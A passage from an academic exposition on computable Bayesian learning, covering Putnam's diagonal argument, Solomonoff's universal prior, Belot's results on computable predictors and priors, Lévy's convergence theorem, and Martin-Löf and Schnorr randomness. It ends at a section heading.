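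To compare rules in the pointer example, we again measure inaccuracy by squared differences, but count only the credence in H. An agent that ignores the pointer and keeps its credence at 1/2 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.25. Rounding the reading to one binary digit, which shows only which half of the scale the pointer is in, reduces this to about 0.2333. Two digits reduce it to 0.2276, and conditioning on the exact reading reduces it to 0.2253. The agent can compute the best rule in this example, so it does not need a replacement.

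In the halting construction, no computable rule is best by the same criterion. If the exact rule gives credence p after some reading and another rule gives c, the other rule's expected inaccuracy is higher by (p − c)². No computable rule agrees with the exact rule with probability 1, so every computable rule loses some accuracy on average. But rounding to enough digits makes the average loss as small as one likes, so for any computable rule, some rounding rule does better.

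The agent also cannot always choose a tolerance for inaccuracy and compute how many digits it needs. In the game with the fractions, a program can take any tolerance and return a rule that meets it. In the halting construction, some number of digits is enough for each tolerance, but Ackerman and colleagues prove a result which implies that no program can find such a number for every tolerance. A theory of updating for computable agents would need a criterion besides accuracy to select one rule, such as the resources needed to read each further digit.

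## Why no computable prior can learn every computable pattern

An agent whose prior gives the true hypothesis a credence of 0 can update correctly and still never learn it, because Conditionalization on evidence with positive probability never raises a credence of 0. This suggests a norm of open-mindedness, which says that an agent should give positive credence to every hypothesis under consideration.

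### What open-mindedness achieves without computation

Suppose an agent has the earlier prior that gives the patterns on an infinite list credences of 9/10, 9/100, 9/1000 and so on, and that the third pattern is true. Every other pattern eventually conflicts with the data. Once the data rule out the first two, the later patterns have a combined prior credence of 1/1000, so the agent's credence in the third is at least 9/1000 divided by 10/1000, or 0.9. Once the data also rule out the fourth and fifth, it is above 0.998.

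A prior learns a stream if its credence in the actual next bit tends to 1 as the data accumulate. Belot shows in *That Does Not Compute* that any positive prior credence c in the stream is enough. Such a prior can also give the actual next bit a credence of 1/2 or less at most log₂(1/c) times, because the prior probability of the bits seen so far never falls below c, and each new bit multiplies that probability by the credence the agent had in that bit. For the third pattern on the list, that is at most six times.

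Even an ideal agent must give most data streams credence 0. At most 100 streams can have a credence of 1/100 or more, at most 1,000 can have 1/1,000 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive credence. But the computable streams are countable, so an ideal agent can number them and give them credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It will then learn any pattern that a program can generate.

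A computable agent cannot copy this method, because no program can list all the computable streams and nothing else. In 1963 Putnam proved that every computable prior fails to learn some computable stream, so no other method would work either.

### Defeating Laplace's rule

The proof uses the prior's own predictions to build a stream that contradicts them. Take Laplace's rule of succession as a simple example. After n bits, of which k were 1s, the rule sets the credence in the next bit being 1 at (k + 1)/(n + 2). The urn in the previous section gives the same probabilities, with 1 for a red ball and 0 for a black one.

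To defeat the rule, write a 0 whenever its credence in a 1 is at least 1/2, and write a 1 otherwise.

| Bits so far | Credence in a 1 | Next bit | Credence in that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 2/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 3/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

On the stream 010101…, Laplace's rule never gives the actual next bit a credence above 1/2. The pattern is easy to spot, but the rule uses only the number of 0s and 1s and ignores their order.

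The agent could repair its prior by giving credence 1/10 to the alternating stream and 9/10 to Laplace's rule. After ten bits of 010101…, its credence in the alternating stream would be above 99%. But the same recipe produces a stream that the repaired prior fails to learn. The agent's initial credence in a 1 is only 0.45, so the first bit is a 1. That rules out the alternating stream and leaves only Laplace's rule. The stream begins 10010101…, and the agent's credence in the bit that comes next is never above 1/2. The agent can add this stream to its prior too, but every computable repair gives a new computable prior, which fails on another stream.

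### A proof for every computable prior

Laplace's credences are fractions, so a program can compare them with 1/2 exactly. For other computable priors, the program may have only approximations, so it could run forever without settling the comparison when a credence is exactly 1/2. Such ties can be common, since Laplace's credences equal 1/2 at every other step.

One solution is for the program to calculate the credence in a 1 to within 1/100, then write a 0 if the result is at least 1/2 and a 1 otherwise. The credence in the actual bit is then never above 0.51, so the prior does not learn the stream. Belot instead replaces 1/2 with a computable cutoff that the prior's credences never equal, so that every comparison finishes. Belot constructs the cutoff digit by digit, choosing each digit so that the cutoff differs from the prior's credence after one more of the finite strings.

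Putnam's own proof rules out even a weaker kind of success, where a computable prior's credence in the actual next bit eventually stays above 1/2 on every computable stream. The proof starts by assuming that such a prior exists. A program then builds a stream as follows.

1. It calculates the prior's predictions along the stream 000… until it finds a point where the credence in another 0 is above 1/2. There must be such a point, because 000… is computable.
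2. It writes 0s up to that point, and then a 1.
3. It repeats the search on the stream that continues with 0s for ever after that 1. This stream is also computable, so the search succeeds again. The program writes the 0s, then another 1, and continues in the same way.

The program writes infinitely many 1s, each at a point where the prior's credence in a 0 is above 1/2. The stream is computable, but the credence in the actual next bit keeps falling below 1/2, which contradicts the assumption. The program calculates the credences at many points in parallel and waits until one of them is clearly above 1/2, so it never has to recognise a tie.

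Both proofs assume that the prior gives every finite string positive probability. A prior that gives some string probability 0 already fails on every computable stream that begins with that string.

A prior that fails to learn a stream must give it probability 0, since any positive probability would be enough for learning. The agent still never observes anything it had thought impossible, because every finite beginning of the stream has positive probability. The fair-coin prior is an extreme case. It gives every finite string positive probability but every individual stream probability 0, and under it the next bit is always equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before.

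### Putnam's target

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam argued that if there were a single correct definition, a machine that followed it would be the cleverest possible learning machine. He required such a machine to be computable and to detect every computable pattern eventually, and his proof shows that no machine meets both requirements.

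Putnam thought scientists could do better by using what he called the hypothetico-deductive method. They consider hypotheses as people propose them, and always accept the earliest proposal that fits all the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the scientists will eventually accept it and never give it up.

Building on earlier work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, Sterkenburg replies in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2019) that this comparison is unfair to Bayesians. Putnam's scientist relies on an outside supply of hypotheses, and no program could supply all the computable ones without also supplying some that never produce a prediction. If the supply is part of the method, the diagonal argument applies to the scientist too, as it does to any computable method of prediction. If it is not, a Bayesian can also have outside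 help in choosing the hypotheses in a prior. For every computable stream, there is a computable prior that learns it, just as there is a computable list of proposals that contains it.

### The universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, working independently of Putnam, proposed a prior that learns every computable stream, and Leonid Levin later made it mathematically rigorous. The construction feeds an endless series of fair coin tosses into a universal machine, which first reads a code for some other machine and then imitates that machine on the rest of the input. Like the type-2 machines of computable analysis, the universal machine cannot erase its output. Let M(σ) be the probability that the machine's output begins with the string σ.

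Levin showed that every computable measure μ describes the output of some machine fed coin tosses. If that machine's code is k bits long, the tosses begin with the code with probability 1/2ᵏ, so M(σ) is at least μ(σ)/2ᵏ for every string σ. Mathematicians say that M dominates μ. Dominance has the same effect as giving μ a positive credence in the prior. If a 20-bit code can generate a stream, then M gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times.

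M gives more weight to streams with shorter codes, and its supporters regard this as a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that M learns computable streams because it dominates the computable measures, and that the proof does not use the preference for simplicity. The choice of universal machine also affects which streams have short codes. For any two universal priors of this kind, there are streams on which their predictions never converge.

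A program can approximate M(σ) from below by running the universal machine on more and more strings of coin tosses, for longer and longer, and adding up the probabilities of those that have produced σ so far. The total rises towards M(σ), but the program cannot determine how close the total is, because an input that has not yet produced σ may still do so.

On some inputs, the machine writes σ and then runs for ever without writing another bit, so M(σ0) and M(σ1) can add up to less than M(σ). M therefore breaks the addition rule and is only a "semi-measure". Allowing this means a program can list all the machines, because it doesn't have to exclude those that get stuck. M can then be a mixture of every semi-measure that a program can approximate from below, including M itself.

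M is exempt from Putnam's argument only because it is not computable. If a program could calculate M to any requested precision, another program could use M's predictions to build a computable stream that M fails to learn. Since M learns every computable stream, no program can calculate M this way.

### Does it rescue a universal learning machine?

Sterkenburg considers two ways in which M might count as universal. The first is that it can learn whatever nature produces. M learns any computable stream, and if a computable measure generates the data, M's predictions converge to that measure's with probability 1. But nature may not be computable. Also, anyone willing to use an uncomputable prior could get the same guarantee without breaking the addition rule by mixing all the computable measures.

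The more promising interpretation compares M with other learners, which may be limited to what is computable even if nature is not. It resembles Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, on which induction succeeds if any method does. Suppose a learner loses log₂(1/p) points when it gives credence p to the bit that occurs, so that it loses one point for a credence of 1/2 and two for a credence of 1/4. If a learner has weight w in a mixture, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that learner's by more than log₂(1/w) points, however long the stream and whatever its bits. For example, a learner with weight 1/1024 can never get more than ten points ahead of the mixture.

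If every semi-measure that a program can approximate from below counts as a possible learner, then M is one, and no other learner can outscore it by more than a fixed number of points. M would then be the universal learning machine that Putnam thought impossible.

Sterkenburg objects that learners have to make predictions, and M's predictions are ratios. The probability of a 0 after σ is M(σ0)/M(σ). A program can approximate both numbers from below, but that doesn't let it approximate their ratio from below. If the current estimates are 0.3 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.6. If the second estimate then rises to 0.6, the ratio falls to 0.5. If the first later rises to 0.45, the ratio rises to 0.75.

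Putnam's proof shows that no program can approximate all of M's predictions from below. The search in the proof only needs to confirm that certain credences are above 1/2, and approximations from below are enough for that. So if a program could approximate M's predictions this way, the search would produce a computable stream that M does not learn. This is impossible, because M learns every computable stream.

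A program can still produce estimates that eventually settle on M's predictions, though they may move up and down for an unknown length of time first. The predictors that can be estimated in this way are exactly those that a machine could compute if it had a device for solving the halting problem. Even if all of them count as possible learners, none is universal. Putnam's argument applies to these machines too, so each predictor fails on some stream that such a machine can compute. The same is true at every level as more powerful devices of this sort are added. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam was right and that there can be no universal learning machine.

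The conclusion also matters for anyone who treats M as an ideal to approximate, as Carr treats the norms of ideal epistemology. A real agent must at some point stop improving its estimate of M and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, so there are computable patterns it cannot learn. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to some version of M, given a suitable choice of universal machine. Telling an agent to approximate M therefore gives it almost no guidance about which computable prior to adopt.

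### What a computable agent may rule out

If "ought" implies "can", a computable agent has no duty to give positive credence to every computable stream. It can still give positive credence to every finite string, and to every stream on any one list that a single program can generate. Belot proves that a computable prior can learn every stream in a family only if some program generates a list that includes them all.

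An agent cannot make up for this by choosing the most open-minded computable prior, because there isn't one. Any computable prior fails to learn some computable stream, and the agent could mix the prior with that stream. The mixture would be computable and would give positive credence to everything the old prior did, as well as to the added stream. Since any computable stream can be added this way, an agent cannot justify ruling one out by saying that no computable prior could include it. The agent must leave out some computable patterns, but it needs a reason other than computability for leaving out any particular one.

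One of Putnam's examples was the hypothesis that red occurs at exactly the prime-numbered positions in a sequence. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the observations just before it. Deterministic laws of this kind produce streams that eventually repeat, and a program can list all such streams. A computable prior can therefore cover Carnap's deterministic laws, including the alternating pattern that defeats Laplace's rule. But his reason for excluding other laws is weak. Someone who saw a light flash at seconds 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 would soon think of the primes, and Putnam was right that ordinary inductive methods could confirm the pattern.

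Another possible ground is speed. An agent could set a time limit, such as n² steps for calculating the nth bit. A program can then run every Turing machine within the limit and write a 0 whenever a machine runs out of time. Every machine now produces a complete stream, so the agent can compute a prior that gives positive credence to every pattern that some machine can generate fast enough. Speed has some appeal as a ground because a hypothesis is no use for prediction if calculating the next bit takes longer than waiting for it. Belot cites a result of Lenore and Manuel Blum that every family a computable prior can learn has a limit on computing time, in a suitably general sense.

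The limit is hard to choose. Belot discusses a similar restriction on which hypotheses about chance an agent must be able to learn, and worries that any choice would be arbitrary. A learnable family remains learnable when finitely many computable streams are added to it, or when it is combined with another learnable family. An agent's actual speed and the time available could determine the limit, as Thorstad would recommend, but a theory that ignores time cannot use them.

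Sterkenburg concludes that every learner needs restrictive assumptions and should think carefully about which ones suit its situation. This fits Colin Howson's view that a prior expresses inductive assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. On this view, an agent may exclude a pattern because of what it believes about the source of its data, but it should admit that this is an assumption.

Like Putnam's scientist, an agent might instead start with a short list of hypotheses and add others as people think of them. It would have to depart from Conditionalization, because conditionalizing on a finite string of observations that has positive probability cannot raise the credence in a stream above 0 if it starts at 0. If a program decides which hypotheses to add and when, the agent's predictions are still computable, so Putnam's argument yields a computable stream that this agent does not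 learn either.

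## What computable Bayesians give up to match other computable learners

Putnam's argument applies to every computable learner, so by itself it gives no reason to prefer one that is not Bayesian. But some programs might be able to learn patterns that no computable Bayesian can. Juhl (1993), in *Bayesianism and Reliable Scientific Inquiry*, proved that ideal Bayesians have no such disadvantage on a certain general type of inductive problem, because whenever such a problem has a solution, some prior solves it. Juhl also proved that this is not true of agents with limited computing power.

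Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988), in *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism*, had already described a problem that both an ideal Bayesian and an ordinary program can solve, but that no computable Bayesian can. The Bayesian updates on this problem are computable, but no program that follows the Bayesian rules can solve it.

Both results concern learners who choose between hypotheses. Belot studies prediction instead in *Mechanical Turkeys* (*Journal of Philosophical Logic*, 2025) and reaches a more favourable conclusion. A computable Bayesian can predict whatever any other program can predict, but to do so it must, in general, remain unsure of its predictions and ignore some of what it knows.

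### Three standards of success

A predictor is a program that reads the bits observed so far and outputs a guess at the next one. The stream is computable, but nobody tells the predictor which program generates it. Belot considers three standards:

- A predictor learns a stream if it makes only finitely many errors.
- It weakly learns a stream if the proportion of errors tends to 0.
- It does better than random if the proportion of errors eventually stays below some number smaller than 1/2.

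The rule "always predict 0" makes seven errors in the first million bits of a stream with 1s only at positions 1, 10, 100 and so on. The errors never stop, but they become so rare that the rule weakly learns the stream. On the stream 001001001…, the rule is wrong a third of the time, so it does better than random guessing but does not weakly learn the stream.

A total predictor gives an output for every string. A partial predictor runs forever on some strings, and Belot counts each missing output as an error. It can still learn a stream if only finitely many outputs are missing along it. Its user has to start calculating the prediction for the next bit while earlier calculations may still be running.

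What programs can learn depends on the standard of success. "Always predict 0" weakly learns every computable stream in which the proportion of 1s tends to 0. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, shows that no program learns all of these streams with finitely many errors. The proof is a version of Putnam's in which the inserted 1s get further and further apart.

### Learning from a list

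One natural method of prediction is learning by enumeration. Like Putnam's scientist, the learner uses the earliest hypothesis that fits the data, but it takes its hypotheses from a fixed list of streams, perhaps with the simplest first. If the list begins 000…, 111…, 0101…, then after seeing 01 the learner uses the third stream and predicts 0. If the true stream is on the list, the learner eventually stops making errors.

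An ideal learner can put every computable stream on its list, but a computable learner needs a uniformly computable list, meaning that a single program can calculate any bit of any stream on it. No such list contains every computable stream.

In 1972 Jānis Bārzdiņš proved that a total predictor can learn every stream in a class exactly when some uniformly computable list contains the class. Given such a list, a program can learn by enumeration. To always have a prediction, it adds to the list, for every finite string, the stream that begins with that string and continues with 0s. Conversely, any total predictor yields a list that contains, for each finite string, the stream that begins with that string and continues with whatever bit the predictor predicts next. If the predictor learns a stream, its predictions are all correct after its last error, so the stream is on this list.

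Belot adds that every total predictor gives the same outputs as some learner by enumeration. Partial learners by enumeration can learn no more than total ones. Once the data conflict with every stream on its list, a partial learner gives no output for those data or any extension of them, so it learns only the streams on its list.

### Streams that name their own program

Other partial predictors can learn classes that no program can list. Suppose the Turing machines are numbered. Belot calls a stream self-describing if it begins with k zeros followed by a 1, and machine k computes the whole stream. For example, 0001010101… is self-describing if machine 3 computes it.

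A simple program learns all these streams. It predicts 0 until it sees a 1. Then it counts the 0s before the 1, runs the machine that has that number, and predicts whatever bit the machine gives. On a self-describing stream, its only error is missing the first 1. On other streams, the number of 0s may pick out a machine that never stops, and the program then gives no further predictions, so it is a partial predictor.

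No total predictor can learn all the self-describing streams. Let L be any total predictor. For each k, form a stream by writing k 0s and a 1, then always writing the opposite of what L predicts. Since L always gives an output, one program can compute all these streams. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, there is some k for which machine k computes the kth stream. That stream is self-describing, and L is wrong about every bit after the first 1.

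This example may seem to depend on a trick. The successful program works only because each stream's opening bits identify the machine that generates it, in the same numbering of machines that the program happens to use, so the program seems to follow an instruction more than it discovers a pattern. The recursion theorem strengthens this worry, because it also implies that every computable stream becomes self-describing when the right number of 0s and then a 1 are added to the front. Without these opening bits, the class would include every computable stream and be too large for any program to learn.

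Belot replies that partial predictors have another advantage that needs no such code. In 1975 Kārlis Podnieks described a partial predictor that weakly learns every computable stream. After n bits, it runs all the machines numbered up to log₂ n until it finds one that reproduces the data and gives a next bit. If machine N generates the stream, the search succeeds once there are 2ᴺ bits. A machine that predicts wrongly no longer fits the data, so the predictor never uses it again. In the first million bits, the predictor tries at most 20 machines, so it makes at most 20 wrong predictions. It may keep making errors forever, because each newly admitted machine can fit all the data so far and then predict wrongly.

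Podnieks's predictor works with any reasonable numbering of the machines, and the streams need not contain a hint. No total predictor can even beat random guessing on every computable stream, since a program can always output the opposite of what the predictor predicts. The reply succeeds for the two weaker standards. For learning with finitely many errors, it does not provide a class of streams, free of coding tricks, that partial predictors can learn and total ones cannot.

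### Turning a predictor into a prior

A Bayesian usually counts as learning a stream if its credence in the actual next bit tends to 1, which Belot calls confident learning. Computable priors can confidently learn exactly the classes that total predictors can learn, so no computable prior confidently learns all the self-describing streams.

Belot also defines diffident learning, which requires only that the credence in the actual next bit eventually stays above 1/2. Putnam's proof shows that no computable prior meets this requirement for every computable stream. But for any predictor, total or partial, Belot constructs a computable prior that always gives the higher probability to the bit the predictor outputs.

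Belot makes the credence depend on how long the predictor takes to output a bit. If it outputs a 0 after k steps, the credence in a 0 is 1/2 + 1/10ᵏ⁺¹, and if it outputs a 1 after k steps, the credence in a 0 is 1/2 − 1/10ᵏ⁺¹. If there is no output, each bit gets credence 1/2. This makes the credences computable, which they would not be if whichever bit the predictor outputs always got credence 0.99. A program could not approximate those credences even to within 0.1 without determining whether an output will ever come.

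| Predictor's output | Steps taken | Credence that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.4999 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.5000001 |
| None | Runs for ever | 0.5 |

A program can compute these credences to any requested precision. If the predictor has run for five steps without an output, the credence is within 1/10⁷ of 1/2, whatever the predictor does later. Multiplying the credences for successive bits gives a probability for every finite string.

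The construction turns the program for self-describing streams into a computable prior that diffidently learns all of them. It also turns Podnieks's predictor into a computable prior. On every computable stream, the proportion of bits for which this prior gives the wrong value at least as high a probability as the right one tends to 0. In this sense a computable Bayesian can match any computable predictor.

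The agent's correct predictions barely improve its score. If it is right a thousand times in a row with credence 0.5001, it loses about 999.7 points under the logarithmic scoring rule that Sterkenburg uses, while an agent that treats every bit as a fair coin toss loses 1,000. An agent whose prior gave the stream a credence of 1/1024 would lose at most ten.

### How much confidence an agent can keep

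The construction makes the agent less confident than it has to be. After n bits, a program could run the predictor for n² steps. If the predictor outputs a bit within those steps, the program could set the credence in that bit close to 1, and use Belot's tiny margins only for slower outputs. These credences are still computable, because a program can check whether the predictor finishes within n² steps. The agent would then confidently learn every stream on which the predictor, from some point on, always finishes in time.

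Some doubt is unavoidable if no program can list the class. Suppose a prior's credences in a 0 were always 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. A program could then predict a 0 if the credence is above 0.6 and a 1 otherwise. It would always give an output, since an approximate credence is enough to tell which side of 0.6 the credence lies on. It would also learn every stream that the prior diffidently learns, so another program could list all of those streams.

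Belot generalises this argument to any fixed margin, such as 0.01. If a computable prior diffidently learns every stream in a class, and on each stream its credences come within that margin of 1/2 only finitely often, then some program can list the class. So if no program can list the class, an agent that diffidently learns every stream in it will, on at least one of those streams, keep returning to near-total uncertainty, however much data it has.

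This uncertainty can't always be rare. Suppose that on every self-describing stream, the agent's credence in the actual bit tended to 1 outside a set of positions making up less than half of the stream. A suitable cutoff would then turn the prior into a total predictor that does better than random on all these streams, which is impossible.

### Background knowledge the prior must ignore

An agent who knows that its data stream is computable should presumably be certain of this. Under the prior in Belot's construction, neither value of the next bit ever gets a credence above 0.51. The first n bits of any stream therefore have a probability of at most 0.51ⁿ, so every stream has probability 0. Since there are only countably many computable streams, countable additivity implies that the agent's credence that its stream is computable is also 0, even though it knows that the stream is computable.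 The agent also expects to get about half of its predictions wrong, even if the stream is one on which it will make only one error.

Belot proves that no computable prior can both diffidently learn every self-describing stream and give the computable streams a total probability of 1. To see why, suppose that one did both, and that it gave every finite string positive probability. Then each finite string would begin some stream with positive probability, and along that stream the credence in the stream's next bit would tend to 1. A program could therefore start from any string and search for an extension after which one bit has a credence clearly above 1/2. It could write that extension, then the less probable bit, and repeat the search. If the program starts with k 0s and a 1, the recursion theorem again provides a k for which the resulting stream is self-describing. The prior favours the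 wrong bit infinitely often on this stream, so it does not diffidently learn it.

The agent could come closer to certainty that the stream is computable by putting 99% of its credence on a finite list of computable streams and 1% on Belot's prior. It would still diffidently learn all the self-describing streams, because any stream not on the list soon differs from every stream on it. But once the data ruled out every stream on the list, the agent's credence that the stream is computable would fall from at least 99% to 0.

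No finite amount of data could settle a bet on whether the stream is computable, so the agent would never lose money on that bet. But the ignored knowledge does affect bets that the data can settle. An agent that always predicts the next bit correctly, but with a credence of only 0.5001, will refuse to pay 60p for a bet that pays £1 if its next prediction is correct. It will refuse a thousand such bets, each of which would have made it 40p.

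### When a refutation takes time to find

Conditionalization can also put a computable agent at a disadvantage in testing a hypothesis, because the agent must give the hypothesis credence 0 as soon as the data contradict it. In *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, Kelly and Schulte (1995) show that a program may be able to refute a hypothesis if it is false, but only after a delay that conditionalization does not allow.

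A simpler hypothesis than theirs shows how this happens. Suppose each observation is a whole number, and H says that observation n is 0 if machine n never stops, and otherwise the number of steps machine n takes to stop. A program can test H. When observation n is above 0, the program rejects H unless machine n stops at exactly that step. When observation n is 0, the program keeps running machine n and rejects H if the machine ever stops. The program will eventually reject H if H is false, and will never reject it if H is true.

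Suppose a computable Bayesian's credence in H would tend to 1 if H were true. If observation 7 is 0 but machine 7 stops after a billion steps, the observation contradicts H, so the agent's credence in H must be 0 as soon as it sees the 0. Only strings of correct observations can leave H with positive credence. A program could then find out which machines stop by searching for long strings of observations that give H positive credence. No program can do this, so no such Bayesian exists.

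Kelly and Schulte construct a hypothesis that makes the difficulty much worse. An ordinary program can refute it if it is false. But a Bayesian's credence in it cannot both tend to 1 if it is true and tend to 0 if it is false. This holds even if the Bayesian has a device that solves the halting problem, or one that solves the halting problem for programs using that device, and so on for any finite number of steps. Kelly and Schulte leave open whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest has the same structure.

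### Less confidence or less learning power?

Ordinary learning does not require this loss of confidence, which would otherwise be a serious objection to Bayesianism. A computable prior can confidently learn every stream that some machine generates within a fixed time limit. The agent has to give up confidence only to learn classes that no such limit covers, where its predictions may come too late to be useful.

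An agent also cannot reasonably aim to learn as much as possible. Belot shows that, as with priors, every computable predictor has a rival that learns everything it does and more. A predictor that always outputs the opposite of another predictor's bit learns none of the streams the other learns. A non-Bayesian therefore also has to decide which patterns to give up, and the self-describing streams are easy to give up because they depend on an arbitrary numbering of machines.

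The demand for a low error rate on every computable stream is harder to dismiss. It is a natural goal that doesn't depend on how we number the machines, and Podnieks's predictor achieves it, while a confident computable Bayesian cannot. But the comparison is uneven, because Podnieks's predictor outputs only bits, without the degrees of confidence that the Bayesian is faulted for lacking. Anyone who uses it to make bets must still decide how far to trust it. A gambler who stakes everything on each output will do well on some streams and be ruined on others.

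The strongest case against the Bayesian norms challenges the requirement to have a credence for every possible string of data. An agent could leave a credence blank until the predictor gives an output, and then give the predicted bit a credence of 0.99. It would confidently make the same predictions as the predictor. Its credences would be coherent, since filling every blank with 1/2 gives an ordinary prior. If the predictor learns a class that no program can list, this prior is uncomputable, but the agent never has to compute the missing values.

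Such an agent gives up completeness, the requirement to have a credence in every proposition under consideration, but keeps the addition rule and Conditionalization wherever it has credences. Leaving some credences undefined seems better than setting them near 1/2, as Belot's construction does, since those values reflect how slowly a program runs more than how strong the evidence is. Some Bayesians similarly allow unsharp credences when the evidence does not support an exact number. Here, however, the evidence may completely settle the next bit, and the agent lacks a credence only because it has not finished the calculation.

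## Convergence to the truth and agreement between computable agents

An agent may want to know more about its data stream than the next bit, such as whether 1s ever stop appearing or what proportion of the bits are 1s in the long run. No finite number of observations settles either question. But by a theorem Paul Lévy proved in 1937, every Bayesian is certain that its answers will tend to the truth as the data accumulate. Some philosophers see this certainty as a strength of Bayesianism, and others as arrogance.

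### Lévy's theorem

Suppose an agent with prior μ conditionalizes on each new bit of a stream, and let A be any Borel event. By Lévy's theorem, the agent gives probability 1 to the set of streams on which its credence in A tends to 1 if A is true and to 0 if A is false. Also by the theorem, if a numerical quantity has a finite expected absolute value, the agent's expected value for it given the bits so far tends to the true value with probability 1.

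An agent with the earlier prior gives weight 1/4 to a fair coin and 3/4 to a coin that gives 0 a third of the time. Its first estimate of the long-run proportion of 0s is 3/8. The agent is certain that its estimate will tend to the correct proportion, either 1/2 or 1/3. If the proportion is really 9/10, the estimate will tend to 1/2, but the agent gave a proportion of 9/10 probability 0.

Bayesians since Savage have used theorems like this to defend their tolerance of different priors. Zaffora Blando explains in *Pride and Probability* (2024) that Lévy's theorem rules out one kind of scepticism, because an agent with coherent credences cannot consistently doubt that it will learn from experience, but that it does not guarantee convergence to the truth from an outside point of view. Brian Skyrms thought it was a mistake to ask why the actual stream should not be one of the exceptions, since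 the probability of 0 is the agent's own degree of belief that the stream is an exception.

### Belot's charge of orgulity

Belot turned the theorem into an objection in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). He argues that such results make "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory", because they require agents to be certain of success even at tasks where failure is typical.

Suppose an agent wonders whether its stream of bits eventually contains only 0s. It has credence 1/2 that someone is tossing a fair coin forever, and credence 1/2 that someone will toss the coin k times and then write 0s forever, where k is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. Now suppose the stream has 1s only at positions 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on. After nine bits, the agent's credence that the stream eventually contains only 0s is about 0.99. The 1 at position 10 reduces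 it to about 0.001. By position 99 it is close to 1 again, and the 1 at position 100 reduces it almost to 0. These swings never end, although the agent was certain that its credence would settle on the truth.

Whatever this agent has seen, a long enough run of 0s would raise its credence above 1/2, and another 1 would then bring it below 1/2. Belot calls a prior open-minded about a question if, after any finite data, some further data would bring the credence to at least 1/2 and other data would bring it below 1/2.

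Belot uses topology to describe how common failure is. A set of streams is nowhere dense if every finite string of data can be extended to one that no stream in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and topologically typical if its complement is meagre. An equivalent test uses a game in which two players build a stream by taking turns to add a finite string of bits. A set is topologically typical if the second player can always force the stream into it. The second player can make the agent in the example fail by adding, on every turn, a long run of 0s followed by a 1, so failure is topologically typical.

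Belot proves the same for every prior that is open-minded about whether the stream belongs to a countable set that contains a continuation of every finite string, such as the set of streams that are eventually all 0s. He regards topological typicality as objective, whereas the probability of 1 that an agent gives to its own success is only its opinion.

Belot's use of topology is open to challenge. The set of streams in which the proportion of 1s tends to 1/2 is meagre, because the second player can keep the proportion from settling by alternately adding very long runs of 0s and of 1s. If an agent should not be certain that a topologically typical outcome will not occur, then someone who knows that a coin is fair should not be certain that the proportion of heads will tend to 1/2, even though this has probability 1 by the law of large numbers. Huttegger argued in 2015 that topology is a theory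 of closeness and probability a theory of rational belief, so there is no reason to expect a general principle connecting them in the way Belot needs.

Other critics change the theory of credence. Brian Weatherson recommends imprecise credences, and Adam Elga would drop countable additivity, though computability restricts this option, as the lottery showed. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) observes that most of the critics do not question Belot's norm of open-mindedness. Zaffora Blando does, because no prior can be open-minded in Belot's sense about every event.

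### What makes a stream random

Hermann Weyl complained in 1916 that theorems of this kind prove that a set with probability 1 exists without identifying its members. For computable priors, the theory of algorithmic randomness can often identify them.

A random stream should obey the statistical laws to which the prior assigns probability 1. But no stream can have every property that has probability 1. For a fair coin, the property of differing from a given stream S has probability 1, but S itself lacks it. The theory therefore considers only the properties that programs can test for.

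Per Martin-Löf introduced the best-known kind of test in 1966. In such a test, a program lists finite strings in numbered batches. For each n, the streams that begin with a string in batch n must have total probability at most 1/2ⁿ. A stream fails the test if it begins with a string from every batch, and a stream is Martin-Löf random relative to the prior if it fails no test. The streams that fail a given test have probability 0, and there are only countably many tests, so the random streams have probability 1.

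For a fair coin, let batch n contain the strings of 2n bits in which the first two bits are equal, the next two are equal, and so on. These strings have total probability 1/2ⁿ. Any stream made entirely of equal pairs, such as 00110011…, fails this test. Every computable stream also fails some test for the fair coin, because a program can put the stream's first n bits in batch n. But a computable stream is random relative to any prior that gives it positive probability, since that probability is too high for the stream to fit in the later batches.

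Random tosses of a fair coin are unpredictable from one bit to the next but regular overall. The proportion of 0s tends to 1/2, rising above and falling below it infinitely often. Zaffora Blando (2020), in *Patterns and Probabilities*, shows that the random streams are also those from which no computable learner, in a suitable sense, can extract a pattern.

Claus-Peter Schnorr proposed a stricter definition of a test, which fewer programs meet. Both kinds of test can be described as giving each stream a score, which a program reading the stream can approximate from below. A stream fails if its score is infinite. The average score, weighted by the prior, must be finite in a Martin-Löf test and both finite and computable in a Schnorr test.

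We can score the test for equal pairs by counting the equal pairs before the first unequal one. The average score for a fair coin is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, which is computable, so this is a Schnorr test. Now give a score of 1 to every stream in E, the earlier event about machines that stop, and 0 to all others. The average score is the probability of E, which is uncomputable, so this is a Martin-Löf test but not a Schnorr test. No stream fails this test. Every Schnorr test is also a Martin-Löf test, so every Martin-Löf random stream is Schnorr random. The converse is false for a fair coin, because some streams pass every Schnorr test but fail a Martin-Löf test.

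### Which streams lead to the truth

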